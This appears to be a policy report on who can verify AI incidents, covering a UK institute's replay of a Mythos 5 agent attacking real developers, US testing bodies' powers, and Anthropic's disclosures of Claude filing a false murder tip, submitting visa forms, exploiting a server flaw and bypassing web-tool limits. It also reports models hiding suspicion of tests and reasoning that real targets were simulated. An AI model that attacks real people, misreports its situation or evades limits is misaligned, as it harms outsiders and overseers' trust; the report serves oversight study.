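The NCSC seems to have played little part in establishing the facts. UK AISI credits it with helping to strengthen security afterwards, and it appears in the August report only as a source of advice for other organisations.

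### Replaying the attack

The October study replayed the incident, mainly to test a possible excuse for the model's behaviour. During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if the test's designers had invented them. If the model had good reason to think they were invented, the incident was mostly a misunderstanding.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task periodically condenses its work so far into a summary and continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues took one of these summaries, from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones such as "people". They then added up to 16 clarifications. Some removed details that the model had treated as signs of a simulation, while others stated that the developers were outside the authorised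 targets or that the attack would affect real people.

From each edited summary, they either let the model continue or asked it direct questions, such as whether attacking would harm a real person. If the model continued, a simulator with no internet access made up realistic replies to its commands. They tested ten models, running 25 trials on each with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to 16, for a total of 225 per model. A trial counted as a continued attack if the model carried out, attempted or prepared for a harmful action.

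With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every trial, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. The excuse therefore looks weak, since the model kept attacking in situations where it would say, if asked, that a real person would get hurt.

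The model nevertheless often reasoned that the developer was simulated, and its arguments were poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. The most common, which appeared in 90% of answers, was that the developer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file for Anthropic's AI coding assistant. But many human programmers use such assistants. The model also argued that the whole environment was artificial because the clocks showed 2026, but Anthropic had deployed Mythos 5 in June of that year.

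All the invalid arguments favoured a simulation over a real person. Mythos 5 claimed more often that the developer was simulated as its attack went on, although in 18 of 25 trials the new evidence suggested the developer was real. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded the model for completing tasks and so favoured beliefs that allowed it to continue. Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, because less capable Anthropic models made fewer such arguments. But the evidence about training is indirect, since the institute doesn't know in detail how Anthropic trained the model.

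Most of the other models also attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. That result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the mismatch between what models said and what they did was clear only in Anthropic's Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, the researchers also tested eight models in 100 similar invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of trials and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. No other model did so in more than 8%, and two never did. When Mythos 5 didn't try, its stated reason was usually a practical obstacle rather than an objection to the attack.

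This evidence helps in deciding how worried to be. If one agent misread one odd situation, fixing the test might be enough, but a tendency that appears across many scenarios is a reason to worry about every copy of the model, at least when someone gives it a hard hacking task and turns off its filters. The study provides no evidence about other kinds of work.

One weakness is that the researchers used Opus 5, another Anthropic model, both to run the simulations and to classify the results. This was convenient and probably harmless here, but it would matter more in a dispute. An investigator facing resistance from Anthropic would do better to use another company's model or have people check a large sample by hand.

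### Anthropic's assessment of the same event

Anthropic published its assessment on the same day as the institute's study. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models behaved much better. The institute focused on the worst transcript and its replays, while Anthropic also examined the other eight runs in which Mythos 5 had exceeded its task.

XenoSpectrum reports that in six of those eight runs, Anthropic found Mythos 5 repeatedly guessing the evaluation computer's password. In August the institute had written that no agent had tried to attack the institute's own systems. Both statements can be true if the computer was part of the exercise. Otherwise, Anthropic found something that the institute had missed or had described too generously.

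Anthropic and the institute disagree most clearly about why newer models behave better. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped. The institute says it can't rule out that newer models behave better because they recognise they are being tested. Anthropic knows more about the training, but it has a commercial interest in the more flattering explanation. The institute's caution seems justified, because in its own scenarios models' awareness of testing rises as their behaviour improves.

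Neither organisation was neutral, since the institute would look better if the model was mainly to blame and Anthropic would look better if the test was. Anthropic's first response leaned towards blaming the test. It said the incident showed the need for a "broader conversation" about how to evaluate AI agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October, though, Anthropic was calling its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", and the institute had admitted to open internet access, poor monitoring and faulty instructions. These concessions make the shared account more credible, because each organisation might have preferred to leave its own out.

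Their agreement is still weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately, because they shared and discussed their findings throughout. To get a more independent opinion, the institute arranged to share the transcripts with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents.

### When a model suspects a test

A replay is informative only if the model behaves as it would have in the real situation. But it may attack more freely if it thinks its surroundings are fake and so nobody will get hurt, or behave better than usual if it thinks researchers are checking its conduct.

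For Mythos 5, neither problem seems serious. In the 100 scenarios, it raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of trials, although when asked afterwards it identified the purpose in 45% of cases. GPT-6 Astra was much harder to study because in 89% of trials its reasoning correctly stated that the responses to its commands were fabricated. The researchers therefore left it out of their main analysis of the replayed attack.

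Newer Anthropic models more often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An *alignment evaluation* tests whether a model acts as its makers intend, including when it could get away with doing otherwise. The 96% may not be comparable with the 2% for Mythos 5, because the figures come from separate reports, and it includes cases where the model merely raised the possibility. Even so, a replay in which Mythos 5.2 behaved well would be weak evidence of how it would behave when it did not suspect a test.

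Reading the model's reasoning does not fully solve this problem, since a model may suspect a test without writing it down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that researchers examined the internal workings of Mythos Preview, an older model in the same family, and found signs in about 29% of transcripts that it suspected a test but wrote nothing about it. An outside investigator would probably need the developer's help to detect this.

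Bad behaviour in a replay is harder to dismiss than good behaviour. Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated when they were real, so a model's remark that "this is only a simulation" is a poor reason to ignore an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating an attack as important evidence despite such a remark. They note that OpenAI has found models expressing the same belief in about 0.76% of real internal work.

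Replays are therefore more useful to a verifier for supporting an accusation against a model than for clearing the model. If a government blamed Mythos 5.2 for a blackout, a hundred replays from Anthropic in which the model left the grid alone would not settle the matter. The original logs would be much better evidence, because they record what the agent did before anyone was investigating it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the December post, warns that many of the properties that let people oversee agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

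### If someone else had held the records

The case is good evidence of the institute's competence and, with some qualifications, its speed. The institute published a useful first account exactly one week after the alert, which would meet the deadline for a verifier, but took almost three months to produce a serious explanation. That timing makes sense in an emergency, because the public needs to know quickly what happened and can wait longer to learn why.

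The institute also showed candour by naming its own mistakes in public when it could have written a vaguer report. Its motives were probably mixed, since the incident also showed why a government might want such an institute, and some disclosure was hard to avoid once it had to notify GitHub and the people affected. But admitting its own errors is different from contradicting a minister, which nothing in July required it to do.

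The case proves much less about mandate, access and independence. The institute needed nobody's permission to investigate its own test, and it already owned the machines and logs. It was also investigating itself, and it did not have to resist a claimant or persuade a reluctant witness.

Suppose instead that an AI company had been running Mythos 5 in a private test and did not want to disclose it. The developer on GitHub would have seen unfamiliar accounts pushing a malicious change, and those could easily have been human criminals. GitHub might have linked the accounts, but its records would not show which model, if any, was writing the messages or what instructions it had. Only the company's transcripts would show that, and the institute has no legal power to demand them.

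The victims might not have noticed anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests run with an outside partner. The two organisations Anthropic could contact had not detected the activity, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

Even a cooperative company can overlook evidence. Anthropic's first search for such cases covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found it in August, after they came across more transcripts while gathering material for METR. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR's involvement evidently helped, but it depended on a contract with Anthropic,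 which an unwilling company would not sign. The contract ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed.

Getting the model for a replay could be difficult too. In early September, about a month after the incident report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of US organisations without first submitting it to the institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The institute later got access and included Mythos 5.1 in its October study.

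If a ministry such as the DWP held the logs of an attack on its systems, the institute might get them more easily than it could from a company, because the institute is also part of the government. But the ministry could choose which logs to share and withhold the rest as too sensitive, and neither the institute nor anyone else outside the ministry would know what was missing. In July, the institute could check its conclusions against the complete transcripts, and so could Anthropic.

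Missing records could also change the result of a replay. Mythos 5 gave different answers about whether its attack was harmful after the researchers altered only a few lines of its summary. They published those edits with sensitive details removed. If a ministry left out a few lines of an agent's instructions, the institute might run a careful replay and still reach the wrong conclusion about who ordered the attack.

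## The US centre: renamed, without a permanent head and publishing little on American models

Most of the companies whose logs an investigator would want are American, so the US centre ought to be the most useful member of the network. It tests models from five leading developers and belongs to the government with the most power over them, though it can't use that power itself. It has had no permanent head since July 2026, and all the model evaluations it has published this year are of Chinese models.

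### Three names and two purposes

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute was to develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to study new risks and known harms.

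Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department's *AI Safety Institute* page describes as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had been passed off as national security for too long. According to NIST (2025), the centre would stay within the agency and become industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research.

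The centre's new purpose was narrower and more national. The centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also compare American models with those of adversaries, look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems, and defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

The third name probably comes from Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. NASA is changing its communications to follow the order, according to its page *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024, since updated). By 28 October the centre had recently been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence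 (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the renamed centre's duties almost word for word as they were in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". An attack on a power grid would fall within the centre's remit as a cybersecurity matter, but its duties are to evaluate systems, write guidelines and coordinate with other agencies, not to investigate incidents.

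### What the centre can demand

The centre appears to have no founding statute. Presidents and commerce secretaries have created, renamed and redirected it on their own authority, and a future secretary could presumably close it the same way. NIST is not a regulator, and the centre's official description provides only for voluntary agreements with developers. It mentions no power to inspect company premises or issue a *subpoena* (a legal order to testify or hand over documents).

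NIST does have such powers over buildings. Congress passed the National Construction Safety Team Act in 2002, after the World Trade Center collapsed. When a building failure kills many people, or could have, NIST's director can send in a team, within 48 hours if practicable. The team can enter the site and inspect records, the director can subpoena witnesses and evidence on its behalf, and the team must publish a report. The Act covers only building failures, so if an AI agent attacked the power grid, NIST would have to ask the developer for the logs.

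The Act is a useful precedent because it gave a standards agency investigative powers without making it a regulator. But investigations under it can be slow. NIST used it to investigate the June 2021 collapse of an apartment block in Surfside, Florida, and four years later had still not issued its final report. A law for AI incidents would also need to require early provisional findings.

Other parts of the US government can compel evidence. The FBI, for example, can get a search warrant in a criminal case and could ask the centre to help interpret what it found. But the FBI would then control the evidence, and prosecutors often have good reasons to keep evidence secret until a trial.

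### The agreements with five developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with the centre in August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI followed on 5 May 2026. A Commerce Department spokesperson said the two older partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

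NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says the agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release. As in Britain, developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can join in through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can take place in classified settings. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

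Classified testing and access to unreleased models would be valuable in an emergency, since the main intruder at Hugging Face was an unreleased model. But it is unclear whether the centre sees models that developers intend only for internal use, because "unreleased" may just mean "not yet launched".

The announcement does not mention incidents or describe any duty to report them, preserve an agent's logs or let the centre question staff. A willing developer could probably treat an investigation as a "post-deployment assessment" and start sharing evidence the same day, since NIST says the agreements leave room for a rapid response. But that flexibility is meant for responding to advances in AI, and a developer that feared blame could say it had agreed only to have its model tested.

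The public cannot easily check what the companies agreed to. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new agreements without explanation. NIST also announced the agreements in an email bulletin, and Microsoft described its own in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, so their existence is not in doubt. But outsiders would need the full terms to know whether a developer that withheld its logs was breaking its agreement.

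### Judging a Chinese rival

In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The evaluation is a good test of whether a national institute can make a credible finding about a foreign competitor.

The evaluators compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). DeepSeek's models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run them, and the evaluators ran them on their own servers. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

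The gaps in security were much larger. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions that the testers planted to divert them from their task. When the testers used a common *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

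Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, an American developer who modifies open-weight models, called the evaluation a political hit piece and objected that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware.

Hartford's objection counts against Lutnick's suggestion that the test scores show a danger in foreign AI as such, but it does not undermine the scores themselves, since a model can be easy to hijack without anyone having sabotaged it. The jailbreak figure matters less than it seems to. The centre acknowledged in NIST's later *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust they are. That applies equally to American open-weight models. The finding about propaganda is the easiest to dispute, because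 someone had to decide which statements were misleading and the test covered only the Chinese government's.

China would hardly accept such a report, but other governments can check it by downloading the same models and running their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute did this with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The US centre had found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. The UK institute got the same result on short tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it found GLM-5.2 level with the slightly older Opus 4.5.

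In July the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they used the 32-step simulated corporate attack that the UK institute had used in the spring. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven. In a separate test on 41 real flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

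These reports are more persuasive than Lutnick's 2025 remarks. The Kimi assessment cautions that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the comparison of overall hacking ability rested on a single benchmark for Kimi K3. The GLM-5.2 report includes a finding in the Chinese model's favour, that it may resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. The agreement between London and Washington is weaker evidence than it looks because the two institutes are close allies and share some tests. A sceptic would find a matching result from Kenya or Singapore more convincing.

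None of this would help much with a claimed emergency. Suppose the centre announced that GLM-5.2 had attacked an American power station. Other governments could confirm that the model was capable of it, but the evidence that it had carried out the attack would be in logs held by the US government and the station's operator. Many would probably want to see those logs before trusting the centre, whose official duties include securing "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards.

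### From April to August 2026

Collin Burns, a respected AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became the centre's director in April 2026 but held the post for only four days. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove him, partly because of the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, raised the same explanation in a letter to Lutnick (Khanna (2026)), but only as something "many believe". Chris Fall then took over and announced the agreements of 5 May.

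On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for reviewing the most advanced models before release. A week later Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal that the White House was restricting the centre. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, unnamed sources told the Journal that officials had ordered a pause in public reports on model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo describes a fight inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much the public should learn.

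Later accounts often describe the pause as a permanent ban, which goes beyond what the Journal's sources apparently said. The report worried members of both parties. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House's cyber and science chiefs asking them to let the centre publish. In the letter (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), he praised the centre for showing the public how Chinese models compared with American ones.

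Fall resigned as director of the US government's main AI testing office after about three months, and the government confirmed his departure on Monday 20 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The next day, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in was the most serious known incident involving an American developer.

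In August, Democrats in Congress sent letters questioning federal oversight of AI. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, describes a letter in which five senators complained of unpredictable oversight and unclear standards for judging whether a model threatened national security. According to MeriTalk, the White House had by then met its deadline for drawing up the voluntary review system, but had not said publicly what the system contained or when companies would start using it. On 13 August, Khanna wrote to ask about the lack of a permanent director and why the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The key findings on GLM-5.2, published in July, cover capabilities and security but not propaganda.

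The centre has still published some work since the reported pause, including reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 and, on 17 September, an assessment of the newer GLM-5.3 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On 24 November it released draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, and invited comments until February (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

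Judging by NIST's list of the centre's publications, the centre last published a full report on an American model in late 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute and tested models jointly with its UK counterpart. Since then it has completed dozens of evaluations, but has published full reports mainly on Chinese models, with American ones as a benchmark. The June pause may therefore have confirmed an existing practice more than it changed one. This practice is a serious problem for a verifier, because the public learns about the weaknesses of foreign systems while the government and the developers keep what they know about domestic ones to themselves.

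### An informal line to the White House

On 8 November 2026 Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office, which the story does not name. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former government officials who knew of the discussions and asked to remain anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre but issued a statement about its wider plans, including Trump's new Super Intelligence Force.

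The account comes from two sources who had both left government, and no document has confirmed it. But it fits events in the spring and summer, when the White House reportedly removed one director and restricted what the centre could publish.

Critics told the AP that the arrangement could politicise decisions on matters as serious as bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the tech industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The centre's budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. If each employee cost $250,000 in salary and overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support, perhaps because it respects the centre's work or because it prefers a tester that cannot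 compel it to do anything.

Some evidence supports the hopeful reading. In September a White House request was enough to interrupt British testing of American models, so a White House request for an agent's logs would probably get a quick answer too. With the president's backing, the centre might get logs within a day that NIST's lawyers could not obtain in a month.

But the same backing would make the centre a poor judge of the president's own claims. If Trump announced that an AI system had attacked the grid, its staff would be checking a statement by the people they reported to. The informality makes this worse, because a phone call may leave no record. With a formal reporting line, Congress or a court could ask who had requested a change to a draft and when. The UK institute is also close to its head of government, but it sits openly within the Cabinet Office and has kept publishing studies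 of American models, including one that exposed its own mistakes.

### How the centre scores

The centre lacks the mandate to verify a claimed emergency because it has no right to open an inquiry. Its recent work on incidents consists of advice to others. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October NIST, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for dealing with rogue AI agents, from preparation to reporting. A NIST workshop on AI incidents drew more than 400 participants in May. The resulting report, which NIST summarises in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as matters for future work.

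The centre partly meets the access criterion. It can test models from five developers, sometimes in classified settings, and could ask other agencies for the victim's records. All of this depends on goodwill or help from the White House. The centre also has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for letting outsiders analyse data without the owner handing it over. A reluctant developer might one day let investigators search its logs if they used such tools.

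The staff are competent, though they are few and some have left. In 2025 they found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI at first thought its other defences made the flaws harmless. The staff then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack and showed that, about half the time, an intruder could take control of the computer the agent was using. An investigator needs the same ability to connect a conventional software flaw with a model's behaviour.

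The centre also relies on outside help. It worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 questions that tests how models handle chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop reports that models usually answered even when they identified the danger. The partnership gives a small office more capacity, but Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. That connection would be awkward if the centre had to investigate a Meta model.

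The centre's record on speed is mixed. The centre and the UK institute published their first findings on Kimi K3 seven days after its release, which would just meet a verifier's deadline. The GLM-5.2 report took 31 days, nine of them after the centre had finished its assessment. Both assessments were planned tests of models that anyone could use. An investigation that began with a request for secret logs would probably take longer.

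Whether the centre is independent depends on who makes the claim. It could usefully check a British or Canadian statement about an AI attack if no American company was to blame. It is less convincing as a check on American developers, because it is their official contact in government and relies on their cooperation. It is not independent when the US government makes the claim. The AP calls it "an independent division" of the Commerce Department, but its acting director, who is also the head of NIST, answers to a commerce secretary whom the president can dismiss.

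The centre also cannot be relied on to publish its findings, at least where the US government or an American company is involved. It has no legal right to publish over White House objections, and the White House has reportedly stopped it from publishing before. If its staff concluded that no AI system had attacked the grid, the public might learn of that finding only through a leak.

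## The October 2026 Anthropic disclosures: who checked the facts

In October 2026 the White House had a good opportunity to use the US centre. Anthropic had found its Claude models misusing real websites, including some government sites, and a new White House task force responded by making demands of the whole industry. Nobody asked for special powers, so the case falls short of a claimed emergency. But officials had to tell the public how alarming the models' behaviour was, and Anthropic held most of the evidence.

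Two of the incidents drew most of the attention. According to a State Department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), Anthropic reported on Thursday 8 October that a test model had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the department's public online form, one in May and 19 in August.

The other incident involved a Philadelphia police website that takes tips about unsolved murders. At 11:27 pm on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in the site's tip form. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached a detective.

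Anthropic said the model had been making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. The company had told it not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms. The UK institute's instructions to Mythos 5 in July had a similar gap.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers more than these two cases. Besides submitting sensitive forms, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses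 in their systems.

Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. They also announced the incident before Anthropic's report came out, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

### "Fraudulent use" or a few bad forms

The White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The State Department official said the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had compromised or hacked its systems. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed over the summer.

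News outlets also differed in emphasis. The New York Times wrote that agents "acting on their own" had tried to gain access to a range of government websites, as quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026). Moon (2026) used a harsher verb, "break into", for the same events in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

All of these descriptions could be accurate, because they cover different things. The State Department official was describing the effect on one department's computers, while the Force was describing the models' conduct across every website involved. A murder tip from a witness who does not exist is false even if a spam filter catches it and nobody reads it.

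"Unauthorized" is harder to justify for the two best-known incidents, since anyone can open the visa form or the tip page. The word fits the server incident much better, because running commands through a software flaw is unauthorized by almost any definition. The Force did not say which incidents it meant, so its statement could seem exaggerated to someone who had heard only about the visa forms. It could also lead someone who had heard nothing else to think that Claude had hacked the State Department.

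The two adjectives also have legal significance. Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal computer-crime law, depends largely on whether someone was authorised to use a computer, and fraud normally requires an intention to deceive. On Anthropic's account, none of its staff meant to deceive the police. Whether a model can have such an intention is unsettled, and the Force did not say whom it was accusing of fraud.

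Each speaker had a reason to prefer its own wording. The Force, then five days old, wrote that the disclosure "underscores precisely why" Trump had created it. A foreign ministry does not want people to think that a chatbot broke into its visa system. Anthropic had already admitted to four break-ins that year and had an obvious interest in making the new cases seem minor.

A neutral investigator could have left out the adjectives and stated, for each incident, which model acted, what instructions it had, what it wrote about the website in its reasoning and what happened as a result. The reasoning matters most because it could show whether Claude knew the visa form was real. The descriptions "fraudulent use" and "no system compromised" fit either case. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the applications were incomplete and that Claude submitted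 them after practice environments failed to load. If Claude took the real form for a practice one, the main fault was in the test, and Anthropic could largely fix it by cutting off internet access. If Claude recognised that the form was real and submitted it anyway, the behaviour was closer to that of Mythos 5 in July and could recur in other settings.

The right policy response depends on which explanation is correct. A badly built test is a reason for one company to improve its procedures, but a model that knowingly files false documents with the government might justify new duties for every developer. The Force announced such duties on the day Anthropic contacted it, before anyone outside the company had published an answer.

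### Who examined the evidence

Almost everything the public knows about what the models did comes from Anthropic. The police did not know about the tip until the company told them, and the State Department's figure of 20 applications came from Anthropic's report to the department. Both agencies could then check their own records. The police supplied the exact time of the tip and established what had happened to it, but did not explain why their system treated it as spam. Police officials also met Anthropic representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). But a submitted form does not show what instructions the model had or whether it thought the case was real.

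The Force also relied on Anthropic, writing in its statement that "the company informed us" that the activity had stopped. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) offers some support for this, reporting that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. That change would prevent another visa application during a test, but it would do less to prevent incidents like those that occurred while Anthropic's staff were using Claude for ordinary work.

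There is no public record of the US centre, the UK institute or METR examining the evidence in this case. Neither the Force's statement nor Curi and colleagues mention any of them. The centre may have helped in private, especially if it was already reporting informally to a White House office. But the Force said Anthropic had contacted it "earlier today", so it had at most a few hours before it described the incidents to the press, which was too little time to read the transcripts carefully. Any outside examination must have come later, when the word "fraudulent" was already in the headlines.

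We can infer little more from this silence. The White House may have thought the incidents too minor for the centre's small staff. But the Force could have made its account more credible to the public by saying that government experts were reviewing the logs. The omission suggests that its leaders did not think of the centre as a body that settles disputed facts.

Outsiders played a larger part in checking the earlier break-ins, which METR was investigating, according to SecurityWeek. But Anthropic searched the 481 million transcripts itself. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. On 9 September Anthropic reported finding nothing else as serious.

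By then Claude had sent the murder tip and all 20 visa applications. The search may not have covered those transcripts, or it may have found them and ranked them as minor. A reviewer looking for break-ins may also have passed over a lie typed into a public form. Anthropic's September statement could be true in any of these cases, because the company decided what counted as serious. An outside investigator would want to choose the search terms, and would probably not want Claude to be the only reader of transcripts about its own misconduct.

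On 20 October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It assessed a report that Anthropic had written in August, a month before Anthropic found the false tip, so it was not a check on the new disclosures. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes call their review "relatively lightweight" and relied on that report alone. Anthropic had the right to redact their work or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and they say they changed none of their conclusions during its review, but a verifier does not meet the publication test if its subject holds a veto. METR expects different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced a plan to give independent evaluators more information.

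Readers could compare Anthropic's assessment of the July attack with the UK institute's own study, but they had nothing to compare the October disclosures with, because Anthropic held the only full set of transcripts.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Force on Sunday 4 October, five days after AI executives signed an accord with him at the White House. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, federal personnel chief Scott Kupor and Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026), a reprint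 of an Associated Press story.

On 9 October, before it had held a formal meeting, the Force announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". It told Anthropic in particular to be open with the affected organisations and the public. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

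The statement does not define "incident", and the intended definition is hard to guess. Large developers might have to send thousands of reports if the term covers every time a model gets round a limit on its own web tool. If it covers only harm to outsiders, a company could decide that a tip in a spam folder had harmed nobody. The Force also did not say which office should receive the reports.

The demand has no clear legal basis. The Force cited no statute or regulation, only a memorandum of understanding that the government had "secured" with the leading developers. Trump has called the September accord "morally binding", which implies that no court would enforce it. A president can direct federal agencies but generally needs an act of Congress to impose duties on private companies. Curi and colleagues note that the Force did not explain how it would enforce the demand or punish a company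 that ignored it. Only ten days earlier, Vance had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Companies may comply anyway. The FTC can order a company to file a special report, and it could treat a broken public promise to disclose incidents as a deceptive business practice. The Pentagon can write reporting duties into its contracts. A developer that hopes to sell to the government, or fears an export restriction, has good reason to cooperate with the Force. Such pressure works best on companies that want something from the government, and it leaves outsiders unsure what companies have to report.

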